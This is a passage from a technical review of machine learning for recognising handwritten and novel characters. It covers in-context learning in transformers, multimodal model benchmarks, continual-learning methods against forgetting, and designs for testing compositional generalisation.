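Applying the formula requires dividing the prior knowledge into pieces. One version splits a network's 512 features into eight blocks of 64, makes a prediction from each block, and averages the predictions. With three blocks, for example, one that responds to grass might give "lion" a probability of 0.05, while two that respond to shape give it 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.52, so the classifier narrowly chooses "lion". Another version adds a weighted average of the old classes' typical features to each image's features. A third combines the two.

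The tests used miniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and photographs of birds after training on miniImageNet. The table gives percent accuracy on 5-way tasks before and after the combined adjustment. All results use the same small network.

| Classifier and test | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, miniImageNet | 56.3 → 60.1 | 76.4 → 78.0 |
| MAML, miniImageNet | 56.6 → 59.4 | 70.9 → 76.4 |
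| Linear, birds | 42.3 → 45.1 | 58.8 → 60.7 |

The gains are consistent and also appear with larger networks and other few-shot methods. But it isn't clear that they depend on the causal graph. Averaging several classifiers that use different features is a common way to reduce errors from small samples, and it needs no causal justification. The linear classifier's larger gains with one example are expected under either explanation. An ordinary ensemble with the same number of classifiers would be a more informative comparison than the unadjusted method.

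The graph is also questionable. Within an experiment, every image goes through the same pretrained network, so D has only one value and cannot make X and Y vary together in the usual sense. The researchers create several values by treating blocks of features or old classes as separate, equally weighted pieces of knowledge. Nothing ensures that a block such as features 1 to 64 corresponds to a meaningful piece of knowledge.

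Yue and colleagues also found that, without the adjustment, a larger pretrained network was more accurate on average but less accurate on the images that differed most from the labelled examples, which fits the idea that prior knowledge can mislead. However, the adjustment helped with similar and dissimilar images alike, which an ensemble might also do. With the adjustment, the share of the network's attention that fell on the object rose only from 25.2% to 26.7% for the linear classifier with one example, a small change if the adjustment really removed the influence of the background.

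The results are also not evidence for or against the causal account of handwriting. Yue and colleagues did not test characters, and they assume that the image causes the label, because classes such as lions and dogs share features like soft fur and may not have independent mechanisms.

### Examples in the prompt

Large multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can classify new characters without any change to their parameters. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* describes the usual prompt, which gives each example image with its class name, then the new image and a numbered list of possible answers. Researchers call this in-context learning. In Rezende and colleagues' terms, it is one-shot inference, since the model does not retain the examples once they leave the prompt.

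In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied where this ability comes from. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot images, followed by a ninth to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be classified had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it from earlier training.

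The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model four examples each of two new characters, randomly assigning one the label 0 and the other 1, so the model could learn the labels only from the sequence. To measure memory, they tested it on a familiar character that was not among the eight examples.

Four changes to the training data improved in-context learning:

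- more bursty sequences
- more classes, from 100 up to 1,600 and then 12,800 with rotated and mirrored characters
- several possible labels for each character, with one used consistently within a sequence
- drawings by 20 people in place of a single repeated image

All four make it harder or less useful to memorise labels, and most did weaken memory. The last result surprised the researchers, because more varied drawings also make the characters harder to recognise.

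Reading familiar digits as well as a new letter requires both abilities. The transformers had both when some classes were much more common than others. They did best when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common class appeared ten times as often as the tenth. The network then remembered the ten most common characters and used the examples to recognise new ones, but it never memorised the rare ones. Chan and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, but could not get them to perform above chance on new characters.

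The ability can also fade. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), a transformer first used the examples to classify rare Omniglot characters, then stopped as the training set grew. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the same effect in a two-layer network, where the number of classes and drawings influenced its timing and strength. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), networks that apply the same layers repeatedly rely more on the examples, sometimes at the expense of memory, while networks that start shallow and gain layers during training seem to keep both abilities.

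### Unknown scripts

Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying the Unknown*, trained a model called Rosetta to read lines of unfamiliar symbols. It receives a picture of a line of symbols with their labels, and a second picture to transcribe. To prevent it from memorising letters, they replaced each label with a number for its order of first appearance. If the labelled line is "abca", the letters a, b and c become 0, 1 and 2, and the correct transcription of "cab" is 2, 0, 1. In another example, c might be 0. Rosetta can also answer that a symbol is missing from the labelled line.

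The training data contained only the 26 lower-case Latin letters, in 4,000 fonts. Tests used 470 new Latin fonts, 100 fonts that replace letters with abstract symbols, and text in languages including Greek, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. In all three tests, the model made errors on fewer than 10% of symbols, including failures to detect missing symbols. Its average error rate on the new Latin fonts was 6.5% when the labelled line contained every symbol needed. A conventional reader with a similar design and the same training fonts had an error rate of 13.6%.

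Rosetta's task is easier than Omniglot's in one important way, because the program draws the labelled and new symbols in the same font and both copies of a symbol have nearly the same shape. The model does not have to cope with two people's handwriting. Some scripts may also have been familiar to the model, because its image-processing layers came from Qwen2-VL, a large pretrained model. The abstract symbols are therefore better evidence of how it handles novel characters than the Greek or Chinese text. Simon and colleagues used only computer-generated images and left real documents to future work.

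No one appears to have published a one-shot score on invented characters for the leading multimodal models of 2026. Two studies from that year come close. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. With Omniglot characters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the true matches and rejected 81% of the false ones, while Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 55% and rejected 99%. With photographs rotated by quarter-turns, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true matches and Gemini-2.5-Pro 85%.

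Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar content, and found higher accuracy on Latin than on rarer Omniglot scripts such as Grantha. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the models recognised fewer than 40% of the matches among handwritten English letters, which are surely more familiar than most of Omniglot. The question also concerns rotation, so a model might answer it badly but still find the right character among 20 upright ones. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

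The other study, *KamonBench* (2026), uses Japanese family crests, which combine a limited set of motifs according to rules. After five labelled examples, Claude Opus 4.7 described none of 20 new crests correctly and GPT 5.4 described one, though both sometimes identified part of a crest. Networks trained specifically on crests made at most one error. This task is much harder than choosing the matching character because it requires a complete description in Japanese, including motifs that the five examples may not have shown.

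### A learned mechanism or broad coverage

Classifying a character from examples in the prompt involves judging which images show the same character and copying the label of the best match. Transformers can learn a general procedure for the copying. One part of the network adds information about each image to the label that follows it, and a later part finds the label whose information best matches the new image and copies that label.

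Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained a transformer to do this with lists of random numbers. They then froze its internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot. The network quickly learned the character task, so the procedure learned from random numbers also worked for characters. This is good evidence of a reusable mechanism, but the mechanism compares things in general and is unrelated to how people write. The experiment used a single image of each character, so the network never had to match two different drawings of the same character.

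The evidence on matching different drawings points more towards broad coverage. AttentiveMatcher's error rate rose from 2.5% to 21% when its background set shrank from 30 alphabets to five, and prototypical networks worsened similarly. This suggests that five alphabets were not enough for these networks to learn how handwriting varies, whereas BPL gained little from the other 25. Rosetta had only 26 letters to learn from, but 4,000 fonts gave it about 100,000 letter shapes.

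A network may need to train on many alphabets to learn the mechanism, so coverage and mechanism are not strict alternatives, and high accuracy after broad training fits both explanations. The difference may not matter to a user whose new script resembles the training scripts, but it does matter when people draw the new characters with an unfamiliar tool. A distance learned from pen drawings may still be sensitive to the kind of variation that a brush produces.

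Outsiders cannot tell how broad the training data of commercial multimodal models was. *KamonBench* points out that they cannot check whether it included the crests, and the same is true of the Omniglot characters, which have been public since 2015. A one-shot test of these models would therefore need newly invented characters, each drawn by several people and kept offline until the test.

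## Adding classes one after another

In most few-shot tests, the classifier discards the new characters before the next task. Someone who adds fifty alphabets to a digit reader needs it to keep them all. A prototypical network can store more prototypes, but a network that continues training on each new alphabet tends to lose its ability to recognize the earlier ones.

### Why an ordinary network forgets

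An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising the probability of one class lowers the others. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) attribute forgetting to what the latest batch of data contains. When it contains only 2s and 3s, a network that fits it learns to give the digit 0 a probability near zero. After learning the ten MNIST digits in five pairs, their network scored 19.9%, about what it would get by recognising the last two digits and missing the other eight.

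The earlier one-pixel example shows the same effect. Suppose the letters A and B arrive first and C arrives later. The second batch contains only Cs, so the softmax classifier learns to predict C whether the pixel is dark or light. A generative classifier learns only that the pixel is dark in 70% of Cs, and it keeps the earlier figures of 90% for A and 20% for B. If the letters are equally common, it assigns a picture with a dark pixel probabilities of 0.50 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.39 for C.

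In causal terms, the order in which classes arrive changes p(y), the frequency of each character, but not p(x | y). The frequencies are easy to correct by counting labels or assuming that all classes are equally common.

An ordinary network stores what it knows about each class in the same weights as what all classes share, so learning a new letter can damage an old one. This is a reason to store the two separately. In the earlier formula for novel characters, a new character adds one entry to p(s | y), the list of descriptions, without changing the existing entries. All characters share the rendering rule p(x | s, z, m), so further training should refine it.

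### Three kinds of incremental learning

How much a network forgets depends on the question it has to answer. Van de Ven and colleagues ran Split MNIST in three versions: task-incremental, where the classifier is told which batch an image comes from; domain-incremental, where every batch has the same possible answers; and class-incremental, where the classifier chooses among all ten digits. The table shows final accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 10% in the third.

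| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| A separate small network per batch | 99.6 | not applicable | not applicable |
| A generative model per class | not applicable | not applicable | 93.8 |
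| Training on all digits at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation is a regularisation method, which means that it discourages changes to what the network has already learned. It estimates how important each weight w_i was for earlier batches, F_i, and adds a penalty to the loss:

(c / 2) Σ F_i (w_i − old w_i)²

Protecting old weights worked well when the network was given each digit's batch but failed almost completely when it was not, because it does not train the network to compare digits from different batches. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest there may be only two ways to make such comparisons. Replay mixes old images, stored or generated, into the new training data, so the network compares the classes during training. The other way is to keep a template of each class and compare each new image with the templates.

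The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because separate networks, which cannot forget, scored 99.6%, slightly more than elastic weight consolidation or replay. When the batch is known, it is therefore more useful to ask whether learning one batch helps with another.

The second column applies to inverted digits. A program could first detect the inversion and then choose a separate digit reader, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cautions that identifying the domain can be hard and is not always the best solution. Real data can also combine the scenarios. For example, a new alphabet from a new scanner changes both the classes and the image conditions.

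### Why permuted MNIST shares so little

Permuted MNIST is a standard domain-incremental test. Each task applies its own random reordering of the 784 pixel positions to every digit, and the labels stay the same.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) puts the number of possible pixel reorderings at about 10¹⁹³⁰. Specifying one takes about 6,400 bits, whereas a shift needs only a direction and a distance. The tasks share the process by which people draw digits, but each reorders the pixels in an unrelated way, so knowing one reordering doesn't help predict the next. Random reordering also breaks up strokes, scattering the ink across the frame. In a normal digit, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which a network can use to find edges and curves.

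Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, compare permuted MNIST to randomly rewiring every sensor of a Mars rover whenever it reaches new terrain. They argue that permuted images look so unlike earlier ones that the network's predictions are uncertain at the start of each task. In practice, new inputs often resemble old ones, and the network makes confident mistakes. For example, a Greek omicron looks like a Latin o, so learning the omicron can directly disrupt recognition of the o. They conclude that permuted MNIST makes regularisation methods look better than they are. They call for tests with more than two tasks that resemble one another, one shared set of outputs, no task labels at test time, and no unlimited retraining on old data.

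The test can still be useful when a researcher wants unrelated tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity* uses a sequence of 800 tasks to study whether networks gradually lose the ability to learn. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also shuffles the labels to reduce transfer further. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses a variant that scrambles a central square in small photographs. The smallest square covers a quarter of the picture, so much of the natural structure survives.

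### Infinite dSprites

*Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test in which the alterations stay the same while the classes keep changing. A program generates two-dimensional shapes by randomly moving the corners of a regular polygon and joining them with straight or curved lines. It paints half of each shape black so that the orientation is always visible.

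The main experiment had 500 tasks of ten new shapes each, or 5,000 classes. Each shape appeared in every combination of five horizontal positions, five vertical positions, five orientations and five sizes, which gave 625 images per shape and 6,250 per task. Of the images in each task, 6,000 were for training. After each task, the researchers measured average accuracy on all the tasks so far, without giving the classifier any information about which task an image came from.

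All the standard types of method declined:

- **Regularisation.** Elastic weight consolidation and two similar methods deteriorated rapidly within about ten tasks.
- **Replay.** Even with 20,000 stored images, accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks. By the end, the store held an average of four images per shape. A more elaborate replay method with 5,000 stored images was down to 40% after 200 tasks.
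- **Prompt tuning.** This approach keeps a large pretrained network and trains a small set of additional inputs that steer it. Learning to Prompt, a well-known example, scored below 60% even after 20 passes through the first task and then declined quickly. Because of its computing cost, the researchers ran it for only 100 tasks.

A larger store would delay the decline of replay, but with fixed computation per task, the network could revisit only a shrinking fraction of the stored images.

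### One exemplar and a shared transformation

Dziadzio and colleagues propose disentangled continual learning, which keeps the memory of shapes outside the network. The memory holds one exemplar of each shape in canonical form, meaning upright, centred and at standard size. The method works as follows:

1. When a new shape arrives, add its exemplar to the memory.
2. Train a network to estimate the shift, rotation and scaling that would turn each training image into its exemplar. The loss is the squared difference between the estimated and true values.
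3. To classify an image, apply the estimated transformation and compare the result with every exemplar, pixel by pixel. The closest exemplar supplies the label.

If the image shows a known shape rotated by 90 degrees at half its normal size, the network should estimate a 90-degree rotation back and a doubling in size. This does not require the shape's name, so the training task stays the same as new shapes are added. This turns a class-incremental classification problem into a domain-incremental problem of estimating transformations.

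Accuracy rose over the 500 tasks because practice at estimating transformations on later shapes also helped the network with earlier ones. It rose even when the network saw each training image only once. By the end, the memory contained 5,000 images, a quarter as many as the largest replay store.

The researchers also trained a network to ignore the transformations and place every version of a shape near its exemplar in an embedding. This invariant network also had an exemplar of each shape, but its accuracy still declined over time, though more slowly than that of a network with no protection against forgetting. The advantage therefore came at least partly from estimating the transformation, as one would expect if the transformation is what all the shapes share.

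After 200 tasks, the researchers added new shapes to the memory without training the network further. The table shows the proportion of altered images of the new shapes that the network classified correctly.

| Shapes in memory | 10 new shapes | 100 new shapes | 1,000 new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| New shapes and the 2,000 old ones | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

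In the hardest case, the classifier chose among 3,000 shapes after seeing a single example of each new shape. This is strong evidence that the network had learned transformations that did not depend on particular shapes.

The memory can also help detect shapes it does not contain. The program compares the distances to the two closest exemplars and labels an image as new if neither is clearly closer. With a threshold of 0.5 on the ratio of the smaller distance to the larger, distances of 0.02 and 0.10 would count as a match, and distances of 0.08 and 0.10 would indicate a new shape. Deleting an exemplar removes a class, which is much harder to do when the class is stored in a network's weights.

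The researchers supplied the true transformation parameters for every training image and a canonical exemplar for every shape. Most real data include neither. The regularisation, replay and prompt methods did not use this information, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the architecture. The researchers also knew that shifts, rotations and scalings were the only alterations. They present the method as a proof of concept and note that real classes may not separate so cleanly into an exemplar and a transformation.

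The lack of variation within each shape further limits how well the method would apply to handwriting. Two images of the same generated shape match almost perfectly after alignment, but two people's drawings of the same letter would still differ. A pixel-by-pixel comparison could therefore confuse one person's tef with another's pel even if the alignment were perfect. In addition to the transformation network, the method would need a model of stroke variation or features that tolerate it.

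### One generative model per class

Van de Ven and colleagues (2021) protect old classes by giving each class its own generative model, trained only on images of that class. The models are variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few hidden numbers z and reconstruct it from them. The order of the classes cannot matter, because training the model for 7 never changes the model for 1.

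To classify an image, the program estimates its probability under every model. It draws S samples of z from the compressing part of the model, q(z | x), and computes

p(x | y) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x)

The method predicts the class with the highest value. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of other methods that store no images. For CIFAR-100, all the methods started from features learned on CIFAR-10.

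| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 19.9 | 18.7 | 8.0 |
| Replay of generated images | 91.3 | 17.2 | 9.2 |
| Class averages with a shared spread | 87.3 | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| One generative model per class | 93.8 | 56.0 | 49.6 |
| Training on all classes at once | 98.2 | 82.1 | 54.1 |

An ordinary classifier trained on images drawn from the same generative models reached only 85.9% on MNIST and 13.7% on CIFAR-10. The models were therefore more useful for classifying images directly than for producing training data, and they could classify fairly well without generating convincing images.

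Classification is slow because every image has to go through every model. The main results used 10,000 samples per class, which would require about 16 million evaluations per image for all 1,623 Omniglot characters. One sample per class still gave 91.1% on MNIST, so a user could skip most of those evaluations.

A bigger problem for few-shot learning is that separate models share nothing. MNIST supplies about 6,000 images of each digit, but a new letter might come with one drawing, and its whole model would have to be trained on that. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest sharing parts of the models, which could allow transfer but would bring back the risk of interference. Bayesian program learning already combines shared and separate parts. It uses the same model of pen strokes for every character and stores only a short list of programs for each one.

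### Features trained for learning in sequence

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, use old characters to prepare a network for learning new ones in sequence. Their method, online-aware meta-learning (OML), splits the network in two. The first six layers compute features, and the last two learn the classes. During preparation, the program repeatedly does the following:

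1. Update the last two layers on a short sequence of characters, one after another.
2. Measure the error on a wider set of characters, so that both slow learning and forgetting raise the loss.
3. Change the features, and the starting point of the last two layers, to reduce that loss.

The features then stay fixed while the last layers learn new characters. This resembles MAML, but MAML prepares a network for a single small task and does not penalise forgetting across a long sequence.

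Javed and White prepared the network on 963 Omniglot characters and tested it on sequences of up to 200 others. The table shows percent accuracy on new drawings after training on 50 characters in a single pass through the data.

| Preparation on old characters | One character after another | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all layers continue learning | 4.6 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary training, features fixed | 21.2 | 54.3 |
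| OML, features fixed | 64.7 | 75.1 |

Freezing ordinary features helped, but far less than preparing features for sequential learning. Knowing what characters look like is evidently not enough if learning one character keeps changing the classifier's answers for others.

OML's features were sparse. An average image activated 3.8% of the 2,304 features, compared with 38% after ordinary training. If the active features were chosen independently for each image, two images would share about three with OML and about 333 with ordinary training. An update does not change weights attached to inactive features, so less overlap means less interference.

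*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati et al., 2020) extended the test to 600 characters. Its method, ANML, adds a second network that takes the image as input and multiplies each feature in the main network by a number between 0 and 1. This suppresses features that are irrelevant to the image and reduces the updates to the weights attached to them. At test time, only the last layer of the main network learns.

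ANML received 15 drawings of each character once, in sequence, for 9,000 updates in total. It then classified 63.8% of new drawings correctly, compared with 18.2% for OML and 44.2% for a version of OML that updates only its last layer. Guessing would be right once in 600 attempts. ANML reached 71% when it received the same drawings in random order, so learning in sequence lowered accuracy by only about seven points.

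A network with no preparation reached 61.8% after 20 passes through the shuffled drawings. ANML did slightly better with one ordered pass, but it had first learned from 963 other characters. The researchers also chose the learning rate separately for each sequence length, which a user who does not know how many alphabets will arrive could not do in the same way.

These results support reusing something learned from old characters, but they do not show that it is the process by which characters are drawn. The training objective rewards features that are easy to update without interference, and such features could be useful even if they did not correspond to anything in a writer's movements.

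### Frozen features and class averages

A simpler method keeps a pretrained feature network fixed and stores the average feature list for each class. It uses the same rule as a prototypical network, but the features can come from any earlier training. If three drawings of a letter have an average of (2, 2) and a fourth has the features (6, 2), the new average is (3, 2), and the averages for the other classes stay the same.

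Dziadzio and colleagues cite results in which this method outperformed more sophisticated prompt-tuning methods on standard image tests. They take this to suggest that much of the success on those tests comes from the pretrained network, and that the tests require little continual learning.

Streaming linear discriminant analysis, the source of the class averages in the table of generative models, also estimates how features vary around those averages. It uses one estimate of this variation for all classes, so variation seen in old characters helps to classify new ones. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, this makes it a simple generative classifier. It reached 87.3% on MNIST with raw pixels as features. On a set of object videos, with a network pretrained on photographs, it matched the separate generative models at 70.8%.

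Frozen features cannot improve, so if they don't capture a small mark that distinguishes two letters in a new script, averaging them will not recover it.

| Method | What stays fixed when a class arrives | What the new class changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled continual learning | The exemplars of old classes | It adds an exemplar and further trains the transformation network |
| One generative model per class | The models of all old classes | It adds a complete model |
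| OML | The feature layers | The last two layers, which all classes share |
| ANML | The feature layers and the network that suppresses features | The last layer, which all classes share |
| Frozen features with averages | The features and all old averages | It adds an average and may update the shared spread |

### A fast memory that does not generalise

*Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) separates the two kinds of knowledge more radically. A fast memory learns what to do but does not generalise. It relies on a slow model, the frozen language model Mistral 7B, to describe new things in familiar terms.

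The fast memory multiplies its input by a fixed random matrix and selects the few memory cells with the highest results. Its prediction is the sum of the values stored in those cells, and learning changes only those values. Different inputs usually have few selected cells in common, so new learning rarely disturbs old values.

The test was a text-based game in which a mouse meets an animal, plant or object in a garden. The memory can query the language model about features, such as whether the thing is red or has a long tail, and then select an action: approach, eat, hide or run. After its initial training, the memory was trained only on two new poisonous species, deadly nightshade and fly agaric. Its performance on the original encounters stayed close to the best possible, apart from temporary dips, while an ordinary two-layer network got worse and did not recover. In another test, the memory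 had learned about hawks but not eagles or falcons, and the mouse hid from all three.

A version for characters might use a frozen vision model to answer questions such as whether a letter has a loop or a crossbar, then store the answers under the letter's name. But Rawlinson and Kowadlo used no images, and they wrote the questions in advance. Their "few-shot" training ran for up to 1,280 steps with batches of 16 examples, far more examples than one drawing of a letter provides. They did not compare the memory with leading continual-learning methods, and they left larger, more realistic tasks to future work.

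### Guarantees for dependent tasks

Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, ask what a learner can achieve when each task's inputs are transformations of earlier ones. For task t, their model is

x_t = g_t(x₁, …, x_(t−1))

y_t = f*(x_t) + noise

The transformation g_t can be unknown and can differ between tasks, but all tasks share the same true predictor f*. Rotated MNIST and permuted MNIST have inputs of this form.

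They prove three results, leaving aside constants and logarithms:

- **Replay with chosen weights.** If the learner stores n_t examples of task t and weights the tasks by how many it has stored, its average squared error falls as 1 / (n₁ + … + n_T). Five tasks with 1,000 examples each count like 5,000 examples of one task.
- **Regularisation towards earlier predictions.** The guarantee weakens by a factor of four for each step back in time. After ten tasks, the first has 1/262,144 of the weight of the last, so the result says almost nothing about old tasks.
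- **Replay with weights that depend on the data.** The error falls at a similar rate to the first result, but only if the weights are almost equal. With five tasks and 1,000 examples each, they can differ by at most 0.02%.

The first result improves as tasks accumulate, whereas some earlier bounds became worse. This is a mathematical reason to expect replay to benefit from a shared predictor, but most character problems don't meet the assumptions. The theorems cover regression with squared error and require the learner to find the best possible parameters. They also require the coordinates of the first task's inputs to be independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

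Each task also needs more stored examples than the model has parameters. The network that van de Ven and colleagues used for Split MNIST has about 478,000 parameters, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. With rotated digits, even the assumption of a shared predictor can fail, because a rotated 6 can look like a 9. The model of dependence also covers permuted MNIST, so the bounds do not measure what a learner gains from the natural process of drawing characters.

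### Choosing a method

If privacy rules allow keeping the old images and there is time to retrain, the safest starting point is to train on old and new characters together, which avoids forgetting. All 32,460 Omniglot drawings take up about 25 megabytes at MNIST's resolution with one byte per pixel, so someone adding fifty alphabets can easily keep every image. If the user will always know which alphabet a picture comes from, training a separate classifier for each alphabet also avoids forgetting.

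When retraining is impractical, the choice of method depends on what the user knows about the shared process. Disentangled continual learning is more realistic if the alterations are known and a program can produce them. For example, the program can rotate a clean drawing by 30 degrees and record the angle, a true parameter that real scans lack. The user should then compare the restored images by features that tolerate differences in handwriting, because comparing pixels alone is not enough.

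If the user expects new characters to vary like old ones but cannot describe that variation, the best first choice is to freeze the features and store their average for each class. This method needs few drawings and cannot overwrite old classes. OML or ANML is worth the extra preparation if a large set of old characters is available and the last layers must keep learning. If the drawing process is well understood, as with pen strokes, a shared model of drawing with a stored program for each character can make better use of a single example.

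Separate generative models make the fewest assumptions about what classes share, and suit a user who has many images of every class. Regularisation alone is a poor choice for the fifty alphabets, because the classifier has to compare characters that never appeared together in training.

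## Testing a claim of strong generalisation

A classifier can recognise a tilted letter by applying what it has learned about how tilting changes any letter, or by matching the image to the same letter seen at a similar angle. Both methods give the right answer, so a test needs images on which their answers would differ. The most useful images show a character far from every pose in which the classifier has seen it, but at an angle at which it has seen other characters.

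### A grid of characters and rotations

A simple version of the test uses 20 characters and eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Half of the characters appear in training only upright. The test then adds five novel characters, with one upright drawing each. The 25 characters and eight rotations form 200 combinations, or cells.

| Characters | Upright | Seven other rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fully seen | Training | Training |
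| Ten upright-only | Training | Held out (70 cells) |
| Five novel | One labelled drawing | Held out (35 cells) |

Each character needs drawings by about 20 people. The classifier is trained on drawings by ten of them and tested on drawings by the other ten, so that no test image is a rotated copy of a training image. It always chooses among all 25 characters.

No character should look like itself or another character after a rotation. Rotating a grid of pixels by 45 degrees blurs it slightly, while upright images stay sharp, so a network could learn that blurred images never show an upright-only character. Drawing every version directly from Omniglot's pen recordings avoids this problem. A second run should swap the fully seen and upright-only characters, in case one group is easier to recognise.

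### What four learners would score

The table gives illustrative accuracies, in percent, for four learners. Guessing would score 4%.

| Learner | New drawings in training cells | Upright-only, turned 45° | Upright-only, turned 90° or more | Novel, upright | Novel, turned 90° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel nearest neighbour | 85 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Network that blends nearby poses | 95 | 60 | 5 | 70 | 5 |
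| Learner with the rotation mechanism | 95 | 93 | 93 | 80 | 78 |

The memoriser is a list of training images and their labels. It scores 100% on those images but does no better than chance on new drawings, so an ordinary test set is enough to identify it.

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the training image with the most similar pixels. When the new image is an upside-down tef, the imaginary letter from earlier, only one of the 95 cells with training images shows a tef. If all the cells were equally similar to the new image, the rule would be right about 1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

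The blending network does well near a familiar pose and badly further away, while the learner with the mechanism scores about the same at every angle. This learner does less well on novel characters because one drawing gives little information about how people vary a letter, but this lowers its score on upright characters too. The drop from 80% on upright novel characters to 78% on rotated ones is therefore the better measure of how well rotation transfers.

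Holding out cells at random would hide much of this difference. If each pose of a character had a 50% chance of being in the training set, three quarters of the held-out poses would have a training pose within 45 degrees. Testing at finer steps, such as every 10 degrees, also helps show whether accuracy falls gradually with distance from the training poses.

Some networks may do worse than blending, as Perin and Deny's did on a missing pose. In this grid, every rotated training image shows a fully seen character, so a network can learn to rule out the other characters whenever an image is rotated. A network that has learned this can be identified by its wrong answers, nearly all of which will be fully seen characters.

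### Unseen values and unseen combinations

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, ran tests of this kind on 17 methods and more than 2,000 trained models. Their images came from four datasets in which a few known factors, such as shape, size and position, determine each picture. The models had to estimate the factors from the image. About 30% of the images were for training, and the researchers chose them in four ways:

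- **Random:** training and test images come from the same distribution.
- **Composition:** every value of every factor appears in training, but many combinations do not.
- **Interpolation:** training omits some values in the middle of a factor's range.
- **Extrapolation:** training omits the values at one end.

The held-out poses of the upright-only characters test composition, since the training images include both the character and the angle, but only separately. Removing one rotation from the training images of all characters would add an interpolation test.

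The score is R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the factor). A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The table shows results for MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robotic arm, and Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of objects in a room.

| Dataset and model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
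| MPI3D, convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MPI3D, DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| MPI3D, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| MPI3D, ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D, convolutional network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

On MPI3D, scores were near-perfect on ordinary test images but very poor on unseen combinations. Pretraining helped the ResNet-50 with unseen values but not with unseen combinations. Methods designed to separate the factors did no better overall than ordinary supervised networks.

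The perfect composition score on Shapes3D is weaker evidence of a learned mechanism than it seems. Schott and colleagues point out that the objects, walls and floor are always in roughly the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot.

They also changed the tests so that only one factor took an unseen value. The models still estimated the other factors fairly well. Most of the error came from the unseen factor, where predictions moved towards the training average, as one would expect from a learner that blends its training examples. For example, a model trained on sizes 1 to 5 might estimate a size of 7 as 5.

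The models date from 2021. They had to estimate numbers, which is harder than naming a character because a classifier can recognise a tilted tef without knowing its exact angle. The results are therefore better evidence of whether networks recover the factors than of how well they would read letters.

### How much of the grid a learner has to see

A failure on held-out cells could also mean that the training data contained too little information. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove when the data are sufficient. They write an image as

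x = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each z_k describes one component, φ_k renders it, and C combines the results. A model that uses the correct C and matches the true process on the training data will also be right on new combinations if two main conditions hold. Every value of each component must appear in training, and each value must appear in enough different settings to reveal the whole component. A shape that is always half hidden behind another fails the second condition.

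Their experiment used pictures of two simple shapes. In training, one shape took only one or two fixed states while the other varied freely. The models drew each picture from a description of the shapes. A network with no separate components drew the training combinations well but scored an R² of −0.50 over all combinations. A network that rendered each shape separately and then combined them scored 0.95. When some positions of one shape were missing from training, the errors appeared at exactly those positions.

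The grid of characters has a similar layout, with some characters shown at every rotation and the rest only upright. Here C could rotate a clean drawing by a given angle. A learner with this step built in could generalise to the held-out cells, whereas an ordinary network has to learn the step. The theorem does not apply directly to the grid, because it concerns drawing from known descriptions and requires continuous quantities. But it suggests that failure on the upright-only characters would be due to the learner, since the training data contain both the characters and the rotations.

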